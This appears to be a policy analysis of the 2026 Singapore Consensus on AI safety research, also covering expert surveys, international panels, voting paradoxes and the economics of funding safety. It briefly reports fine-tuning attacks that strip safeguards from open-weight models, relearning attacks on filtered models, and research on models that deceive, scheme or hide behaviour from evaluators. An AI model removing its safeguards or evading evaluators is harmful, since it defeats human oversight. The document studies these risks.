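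Users can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An attacker with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful modification slow and expensive.

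The Singapore group proposes work on three methods. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Another is "unlearning", which should suppress a dangerous ability after training and resist attempts to restore it. The third is to test models before release by fine-tuning them for harm, as a malicious user would. The group also wants better ways to trace modified models after release, and stronger defences in society in case these measures fail.

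The main evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which used a two-stage filter. The first stage searched each document for keywords drawn from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Documents with two or more of these keywords went to a small classifier, which checked whether the text was really about dangerous biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

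The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The strictest filter dropped every document that the keyword list caught, without using the classifier, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the team fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the model's parameters) and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times better than methods applied after training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

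This result is strong but limited. The models were trained on about 550 billion tokens, and even the longest attack used less than a thousandth as much text. A determined group with enough suitable material could go further. The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues tested their knowledge of harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous biology. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

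Other results are mixed, and OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective when they applied a version of it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filtering, which are hard to compare because developers often do not publish how much data they removed. They think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and that it does not work well against narrow scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic language. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Mistakes in filtering are also expensive, because a developer may discover them only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

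The evidence for unlearning is weaker. The 2025 edition reported that attackers could often undo protections against tampering in dozens of steps. In 2026 the group reported that the best unlearning methods withstand at most several hundred steps when people other than the inventors attack them. Inventors often report thousands, but *TamperBench* (2026) finds that studies differ too much in their attacks, assumptions and measures to judge the methods reliably. The increase from dozens to hundreds may reflect better methods or only different tests.

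Testing models by fine-tuning them for harm is the least developed of the three, because few developers do it and researchers disagree on how to estimate the worst case.

Some of the key evidence in this entry comes from people who also worked on the agenda. Stephen Casper, one of the 2026 edition's lead writers, was co-first author of *Deep Ignorance* and led the paper on open problems. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and does not make the results wrong, but it makes replication by an unconnected team more valuable, particularly on a larger model.

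The entry also shows how an idea can leave the list. In 2025, Song and colleagues suggested teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous topics. A few months later, O'Brien and colleagues tried training on synthetic documents of this sort and reported negative results. The group left the idea out of the 2026 entry without giving a reason, but one would hope to see such a change after a failed experiment.

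### What a project plan would add

A funder who wanted to act on section 2.2.5 would still have to do most of the planning. The right-hand column of the table below is only an example of what a plan might contain.

| Element | What the 2026 edition provides | Example for open-weight safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Three groups of priorities singled out in the summary, in no stated order | Pay for data filtering before unlearning |
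| Milestone | None | A filtered model ten times larger withstands the same attack |
| Cost | None | A budget for training several models from scratch |
| Responsible party | None for research tasks | One laboratory trains the models and another attacks them |
| Deadline | Warnings that some work is urgent within months | Results before the next edition |
| Measure of success | Past results, but no target | A minimum cost of attack, under an agreed test |

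The companion report goes further by assigning responsibilities under each principle to the company that builds an agent, the company that deploys it and, in many cases, the cloud provider. It can do this because these companies already exist and control the relevant systems, whereas nobody is in charge of inventing a better unlearning method.

Some of the gaps are therefore sensible. A group without money or staff cannot usefully set deadlines for other people, and nobody can schedule a discovery. The lack of a measure of success is harder to defend. Choosing a standard attack and reporting in each edition how long the best safeguards withstand it would take little effort, and readers could then tell whether the change from dozens of steps to hundreds was progress.

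### Catalogues, surveys and calls for proposals

Other groups have organised the same kind of material in different formats, the most thorough of which is the long catalogue of open problems. The best-known example, published by Anwar and colleagues in 2024, was a source for both Singapore editions. It describes 18 challenges in about 100 pages and poses more than 200 research questions, each requiring roughly as much work as a doctoral dissertation. The challenges cover scientific understanding of language models, methods of development and deployment, and social questions, including governance and the effects on jobs.

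Anwar and colleagues wrote their catalogue mainly for junior researchers and newcomers to the field. It gives the motivation, background and earlier work for each challenge, and readers can take the challenges in any order. A doctoral student could find a topic in an afternoon. A funder would get less from it, because 200 questions of similar size give little idea of where to start. Catalogues also go out of date. In 2024, agents and the interactions between them accounted for two of the 18 challenges, and two years later the Singapore group published a separate report on agents. The format also works on a smaller scale, as in the paper by Casper and colleagues on open-weight models, which covers 16 problems in a single field.

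A survey can produce the ranking that catalogues lack. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. (Joe O'Brien, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, led this survey, and Kyle O'Brien led the filtering experiment.) The team invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background worked in universities, and only one worked mainly for a government.

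Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

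| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
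| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The numbers in brackets are a reason for caution, since only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have ranked third. Respondents also chose which fields to rate, and some may have favoured their own. The published list of the 15 most promising areas includes two that score below the survey's minimum of 4 for tractability. The survey team advises readers to treat the results as directional.

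The survey's broad pattern is more reliable than its exact ranking. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, while traditional machine-learning theory ranks near the bottom. Unlike the Singapore list, the survey also rates importance separately from tractability, meaning whether a small grant can advance the work. Access control, which limits who can use a system and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A government with a large budget might reasonably start with access control, but a small foundation probably should not.

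A funder's call for proposals is the format closest to a project plan, because it has a budget and a closing date, and each successful application makes a particular team responsible for a piece of work. The American philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for work in 21 areas in a call that closed in April 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. One area was whether models can hide dangerous behaviour from evaluators. A call also reflects the judgement of one funder, who does not need anyone else's agreement.

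A long list is too expensive for a funder to adopt whole. At the survey's figure of $10 million per area, all 105 areas would cost just over $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have paid for four.

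## How the experts reach agreement

The Singapore group had a small committee circulate a draft, received comments from more than 100 people, and published the result as a synthesis of "broad consensus". It mentions no vote in its account of how it wrote either edition. Other international bodies of experts give more power to a chair, to governments or to individual signatories. The procedure affects both what they can agree on and how quickly.

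### From draft to consensus in Singapore

Song and colleagues began the 2025 edition by combining the research proposals in the first *International AI Safety Report* with 13 other frameworks, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, NIST and the British institute. A planning committee of eight turned this material into a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending the conference. Participants commented in writing and in person, the draft went through several revisions, and the Consensus appeared within weeks of the conference.

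The meeting lasted one day. If 100 people had spoken in turn for eight hours, each would have had less than five minutes, so the committee's draft and the written comments probably settled most of the content.

The 2026 edition started from the 2025 one. A 14-member steering committee and all the participants received a draft, and the group revised it several times in response to comments, including those made at a two-day meeting in May. The lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The host government also took part through IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, which had a seat on the committee and supplied two of the seven writing coordinators.

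All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed on. The newcomers included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and three people from Chinese institutions.

Starting from a draft is quick and keeps a document with 100 contributors readable, but it also gives the drafters an advantage. Participants can suggest replacements for sentences they dislike, but to change how the whole field is divided, they have only a few weeks to persuade the people who chose the divisions.

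Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues do not say what share of contributors must support an entry before it counts as broad consensus, or who decides when two comments conflict. They report "a high level of agreement" on priorities and some points of disagreement, but not who disagreed or about what. Readers therefore cannot tell which entries everyone considered vital and which ones most people only tolerated.

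The people named at the front are contributors rather than signatories, so being listed doesn't mean they would defend every entry. In 2025 they spoke for themselves and not for their employers, which probably made it easier for people to take part but also limits what the list can prove.

### Four other procedures

The *International AI Safety Report* has a chair, Yoshua Bengio, who can settle disagreements. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under him, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the panel gave only technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate.

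The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* sets out the rules for disputes. The chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. The official summary of these rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), allows the writers to note dissenting views in the text. A government's nominee can therefore record an objection but cannot block a finding.

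The UK government said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was among the models for the report's guiding principles. But the IPCC gives governments much more control. As Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) consider governments' line-by-line approval of the summary the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence.

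The UN's panel on AI began with very few rules. An open call attracted more than 2,600 candidates, the Secretary-General drew up a shortlist, and member states appointed the 40 experts. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must now write its procedures, a job that member states did for the IPCC.

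*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper by Julia Morse, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall, suggested a compromise: an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts. The United Nations panel has no such council. In its preliminary report, the panel states that it "exercised full discretion" over the content and that the text represents a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. It also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

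The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings of mostly Chinese and Western scientists. Participants spend a few days together and then sign a short statement, so everyone who signs endorses all of its demands. At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, they called on governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, and on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

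In Beijing in March 2024, the participants named five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or keep misleading people about its ability to do any of these things. A statement from Venice that September called on states to prepare together for AI emergencies, and one from Shanghai in July 2025 called on governments to require safety assurances from frontier developers.

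Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have all convened these meetings, and all four sit on the 2026 Singapore committee. So the same people have called for compulsory registration in one setting and left policy out in another. A few dozen scientists who already share a concern can sign a demand for regulation, and anyone who objects can decline to sign. More than 100 conference participants, including company staff and civil servants, would have found it much harder to agree on such a demand.

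| Body | Who controls the text | What governments do | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | A committee and writing team, after comments from participants | Singapore hosts and helps to write; other officials comment as participants | About two months from the 2026 meeting to publication |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair and the writers | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | About a year, including planning |
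| UN Panel | Its 40 members | Appoint the members but do not approve the text | Four months for the preliminary report, then annual |
| IPCC | Scientists write; governments approve the summary | Help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Six to seven years |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The signatories | No formal role | A meeting of a few days |

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. A six-year assessment begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, would come out at the end of 2028. However, Oweke points out that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that the UN panel's thematic briefs, its quickest product, receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

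The slow procedure also gives the IPCC unusual political weight. A government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. It can dismiss the Singapore Consensus that way because it never agreed to it. But governments can also use the approval process to insist on weaker wording, and Oweke reports that IPCC approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised.

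None of the AI bodies is fully independent of governments. The British AI Security Institute and Mila provide the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page, the government nominees are also responsible for sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries. This arrangement is sensible for an annual report because the writers keep control of the science and each participating country has at least one expert who can explain the text to ministers.

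### Why agreement on a list is not agreement on an order

All these procedures can produce a list of important problems. Ranking the problems is harder, even when everyone is reasonable and nobody opposes any topic. Suppose three equally large camps of researchers have to rank evaluation (E), alignment (A) and resilience (R).

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
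| Evaluation camp | E | A | R |
| Alignment camp | A | R | E |
| Resilience camp | R | E | A |

All three camps think that all three topics deserve support, so they unanimously approve a list containing them. When the topics are compared in pairs, E beats A by two camps to one, because the evaluation and resilience camps both place E above A. A beats R by the same margin, because the evaluation and alignment camps both place A above R. Although E beats A and A beats R, R beats E, because the alignment and resilience camps both place R above E.

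The majority's preferences therefore run in a circle. Whichever topic ranks first, two-thirds of the researchers prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second does not resolve it, because each topic scores three.

A chair who knows the camps' preferences can also choose the winner by setting the order of the votes. If the researchers first vote between E and A, E wins and then loses to R. If they start with A and R, A wins and then loses to E. If they start with R and E, R wins and then loses to A. The topic left out of the first vote always wins, even though the researchers' preferences stay the same.

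The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. He set a few modest conditions for a voting rule. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person should dictate the result. With three or more options, no rule that combines individual rankings can meet these conditions and always produce a consistent group ranking.

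Not every group of experts has this problem. If three people rank three topics at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, produce a circle. The risk grows with the length of the list. When many voters rank ten topics at random, the chance that no topic beats all the others is about one half. Real opinions are not random, and shared views about what is urgent would normally make a circle less likely.

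Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues concede in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. A clear majority may favour one order over a minority's objections, or majority preferences may run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Without a ballot, nobody can tell which. The disagreement does help to explain why the agenda has no ranking. Contributors lose very little when someone else's topic is added to the list, whereas a ranking would imply that some of their fields matter less than others.

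The lack of a priority order matters most to a funder with only one grant to award. The specialist survey led by Joe O'Brien produced an order by averaging numerical ratings instead of combining rankings. Averages cannot place A above B, B above C, and C above A, but averaging assumes that one person's 4 out of 5 means the same as another's.

The Singapore group could learn more about its disagreements with very little effort, because it already has a list of topics and more than 100 informed people. An anonymous ballot, published in full, would show which topics have strong support, which divide the contributors, and whether the topics can be ranked by majority preference.

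### Whom the experts speak for

The Singapore group says it has tried to summarise points of agreement among AI researchers "across the world". Its 2026 meeting drew people from 13 countries, compared with the United Nations' 193 members. Judging by their listed institutions, all 14 members of the steering committee work in North America, China or Singapore. The wider list of contributors is more varied and includes an Indian ministry, the EU's AI Office and the UN Development Programme, but few institutions from Africa or Latin America.

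Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that they drafted the text in English, that contributors came from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. They also say that 3.7 billion people do not use the internet, although the UN's telecommunications agency puts the figure at 2.2 billion.

The language experts work in can affect what they agree on. Chinese, for instance, has one common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking governments have recently argued over the difference and renamed institutes because of it. A glossary in English cannot show whether Chinese contributors would distinguish the two in the same way, or at all.

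Many of the 2026 contributors work for companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed, though none of these four companies was on the 2025 list. Company employees know things about advanced models that outsiders do not, but their employers have a stake in which problems count as urgent and in whether the answer is more research or stricter rules. University researchers also have a stake, since they may later apply for the funding that the agenda recommends.

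There is little sign that the companies softened the text. The 2026 edition states that developers lack the incentives to use existing safeguards, a criticism that a company lawyer would probably have cut. Attendance could introduce a subtler bias. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called warnings of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S.", and his name is on neither list. People who think the dangers are exaggerated have less reason to attend a meeting in Singapore about them, so a consensus among participants may overstate agreement in the field.

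The *International AI Safety Report* has wider official backing, but in 2026 it lost its most important supporter, the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, shortly before the report came out.

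The report went ahead despite the refusal, because no government has a veto over it. Under the IPCC's procedure, a determined American delegation could have held up the summary. The report still drew on American expertise. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. But it lost the endorsement of the US government, which has the most power over the companies it describes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues name 29 countries, including China, that nominated advisers.

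The United States did take part in some of these processes, including the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth. The delegation was at working level, the rank a country sends when it wants to be present without lending much prestige.

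The preparations for Geneva offer the best available test of whether the rest of the world shares safety researchers' priorities. The United Nations received 1,532 written submissions from governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and others. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

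The split is real but may be smaller than it sounds. The form that the OECD (2026) completed let each respondent choose up to four of the seven themes in the UN resolution and did not require a ranking. "First" therefore probably means the theme that most members of a group selected, and a government could select both capacity-building and safety. Like the Singapore list, the result shows what people approve of but not what they would give up.

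Even so, it weakens any claim that the Singapore priorities are global in more than a technical sense. A health ministry with no engineers who can test a model will get little from a better method for detecting evaluation awareness. It needs people who can apply existing methods, and evidence that those methods work in its own languages. The Singapore group lists safety tests across many languages as a research problem, but its scope excludes training and equipping testers, which many governments need first.

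### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

The UN panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, so it has a better claim to represent the world than the Singapore group. A week after the panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either states or industry.

Their most concrete complaint is about money. The panel lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. But Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, so readers might reasonably want to know what shares and research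 grants the members hold.

Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handles disagreement. They find a "smoothed broad consensus" in the panel's text, although its mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. They ask how the panel chose its topics, and suspect that it emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk because of its best-known members' research interests. They also think the panel relies too heavily on evidence from AI developers and groups close to them, even though it warns that developers conduct many of the safety tests on their own systems.

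Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's reports. But the panel says it had full discretion over the content, which, if accurate, rules out anything like the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The charge of a narrow focus is also debatable, since the report has separate chapters on the economy, on human rights and democracy, and on culture and child safety. The panel sets out conflicting findings on some subjects, such as employment, but does not say which members disagreed with which conclusions or how it settled those disagreements.

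The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July, and its members had to work out their methods in those four months while meeting mostly online. Oweke considers the rules unfinished and expects the choices made before the first full annual report to decide whether the panel gains authority. On that view, the critics have found gaps in an institution that is still taking shape. Those gaps still need filling before May 2027, when governments are due to use the next report.

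According to Oweke, governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat now sits inside that office, which has its own policy aims. They want a firewall between the secretariat and the office, and pooled funding so that nobody can link a particular government's money to a particular report.

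The critics and their publisher also have connections, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum, one of the five critics, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Tucker and colleagues also propose a published method for reaching conclusions, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and records of the panel's deliberations. Declarations of interest should be the easiest to adopt, because other scientific bodies already require them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the public version, and they are probably right for a panel that includes company employees. Publishing the deliberations is riskier, because a scientist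 whose government dislikes a finding may speak less freely if her remarks appear under her name. The panel could instead publish the competing arguments and the number of members who supported each, without naming them.

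## Why rivals can agree on research and why few pay for it

Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei all contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, although their employers compete for customers and their governments compete for technological advantage. The Singapore Consensus explains this cooperation by describing much safety research as an "area of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers can share with little risk. It compares AI with aviation. Boeing and Airbus compete for the same airlines' orders, but they share safety information and work on common standards. Knowing why an aircraft crashed gives neither company much advantage, and a crash can put passengers off flying on either company's planes.

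The group thinks the same is true of AI, because an incident anywhere can cause harm across borders and turn the public against the whole technology. It lists certain verification mechanisms (ways to check another party's claims about its AI), risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where competitors could work together. It also suggests that companies share their thresholds for unacceptable risk. The group makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could exclude a lot, since a developer may regard its best testing methods as trade secrets.

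Aviation also had advantages that AI lacks. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes how national concerns about particular airlines grew into international frameworks for certifying aircraft. A manufacturer gives up less by sharing safety data when its rivals have to meet the same standards. No international body certifies AI models before release. Unlike work on preventing crashes, which does not make an aircraft a better weapon, some methods for making an AI system safer also make it more capable.

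### Where rivals could cooperate

The Singapore group cites *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) for its examples of mutual interest. Two of that paper's 22 authors, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, also led work on the 2026 agenda, so the citation is not independent support.

Rivals have often cooperated on dangerous technology when it suited them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The Americans were ahead in this technology, but they were safer if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by mistake, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory with certified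 sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance what the other could see.

Chinese and American scientists already work together a good deal. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. Their leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and a year later agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

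Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of cooperating on AI safety. Joint research could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. It could help one country catch up with another. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI. For instance, to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak. And a partner acting in bad faith could plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a shared system) or misuse computers meant for the project.

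They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
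| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is a good area for rivals to work on together because it mostly confirms what a party has already said. A method for proving how much computing power went into a training run, for example, does not help anyone build a better model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a country that helped to design the checking device could build in a way to fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

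Protocols, such as company safety frameworks or a common definition of an "AI incident", carry the least risk because they record what all parties already know. Countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies. The paper cites Chinese firms promoting telecommunications standards that suit them, but treats such misuse as the exception.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Shared testing software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, gives away much less. Evaluations are awkward because testers have to draw out the most a model can do, and the methods they use can also improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.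 A test for weapons knowledge also requires experts who have that knowledge. Tests for bias or false statements don't require such experts, and tests in many languages need foreign partners.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, but they don't advise against work on the other two areas. The Singapore group's list only partly matches this conclusion, because it names "risk evaluations" as an area of mutual interest, while the paper the group cites puts evaluations among the harder areas. The evaluations described as most urgent in the Singapore agenda, for biological and cyber misuse, are also the most sensitive. The joint testing that the paper gives as a precedent was between Britain and the United States, which are allies.

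The paper's ratings are judgements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. This omission matters for protocols, which are safe to share because they add little new knowledge. Rivals may therefore find it easiest to cooperate on research that has the least left to discover.

Contributing to an agenda is easier still. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus had to say which problems matter, but they did not have to open a data centre, hand over a model, reveal a testing method or spend any money.

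### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A stable climate is an example. Fish in the open ocean are not, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest. A satellite network isn't either, because its owner can shut out people who don't pay. Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety is a global public good. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every other developer can use it, and people in countries with no AI industry are safer too.

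The laboratory bears the whole cost, however, and gets only part of the benefit. Each company or government is therefore tempted to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warned in 2023 that safety might be "underfunded by default" for this reason, and proposed an international project that would give safety researchers computing power, engineers and access to models.

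Only the knowledge is a public good. The chips, money and specialists needed to produce it are scarce, and a researcher who works for one laboratory is unavailable to another.

Blomquist and colleagues also set out the main objection to sharing, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Many safety methods make AI more useful and so more powerful. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers made chatbots better behaved and better at their tasks. A government that fears its rival's AI more than it fears accidents may therefore want to keep such methods secret.

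They try to separate work that is safe to share from work that is not. The first group includes incident procedures, documentation standards, access controls and tools that detect harmful content. The second includes alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems, which are more likely to advance capabilities. The distinction is hard to maintain even in their own paper, which uses interpretability as an example of the paradox and later lists it among the work that can be separated from capabilities. Both descriptions are probably right, since a tool that shows why a model fails can help an engineer make it safer or just more capable.

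This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason not to agree on priorities, because a list of problems reveals very little. For sensitive results, Blomquist and colleagues suggest going through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principle of a method without the technical details. The objection does narrow the argument from public goods, because a result kept secret protects only its owner's systems and perhaps their users.

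They also see a political danger in the term. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may feel less responsible for it. Companies may also spend less on research if others expect them to give the results away.

### Ten funders and one shared bill

A simple example shows why agreement does not lead to funding. Suppose ten funders agree completely on the most important research problem. Each can spend 1 unit on it or nothing, and every unit spent returns 0.3 units to each of the ten, including those who did not pay.

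| Other funders who pay | A funder's result if it does not pay | A funder's result if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.7 |
| Three | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Nine | 2.7 | 2.0 |

A funder that pays alone spends 1, gets back 0.3 and loses 0.7. If all ten pay, each gets back 3 and gains 2. But if the other nine pay, a funder that keeps its money gains 2.7. Paying therefore leaves a funder 0.7 worse off whatever the others do. If each considers only its own return, nobody pays, and each misses out on a gain of 2.

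This result holds for a wide range of numbers. If each unit spent returns r to each of N funders, a funder loses by paying whenever r is below 1, but the group gains whenever N times r is above 1. With ten funders, the problem therefore arises at any r between 0.1 and 1. All the funders in the model already agree that the research is worth doing, so another conference to strengthen the consensus would not help.

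A funder with an unusually large stake could help, because it might get back more than it spent and would then pay whatever the others did. Blomquist and colleagues call such a funder a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. They think that great powers might be privileged groups in AI safety, though powers acting separately could also make the race between them worse.

Funders could also sign a contract that takes effect only when a fourth joins. If four of the ten paid, each would end up 0.2 better off than if nobody had paid, so signing is worthwhile even though the six outsiders would get 1.2 each for free. Three would be too few, since each would lose 0.1.

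If the same funders meet every year, each can threaten to stop paying if another stops. A funder who skipped a year would save 0.7 that year but lose 2 in every later year. The threat works only if the funders can see who has paid and would carry it out.

If a government adds more than 2.33 units of public money to each unit that a funder spends, the funder's own return rises above 1 and paying becomes worthwhile even alone. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes quadratic financing, in which the public top-up grows with the number of contributors. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of all contributions. If each contributor gives 1 unit, a single contributor gets no top-up, two bring the total to 4, three to 9 and ten to 100.

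In the model, the first funder to pay would still lose 0.7 units, and the second would lose 0.1. The third would raise the total by 5 units and get back 1.5 for the 1 it paid, a gain of 0.5. Every later funder would also gain by joining, which removes the incentive to free-ride, but the first two would still have to be persuaded to pay. The solution is expensive because the government would have to add 90 units to the ten funders' 10. The proposal would take that money from a public insurance programme for AI developers, so it requires much more than a list of priorities.

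### Two laboratories and one reporting format

Suppose two laboratories want to learn from each other's accidents and can write their reports in either of two formats. If both use the same format, each gains 1, because it can combine the other's reports with its own. If they use different formats, neither gains anything.

Neither laboratory has a reason to free-ride here, because each does best by using the format it expects the other to use. They only need to know which format to expect. A respected group may solve that problem by publishing a document that names format A, even if the group has no budget and no power to punish anyone.

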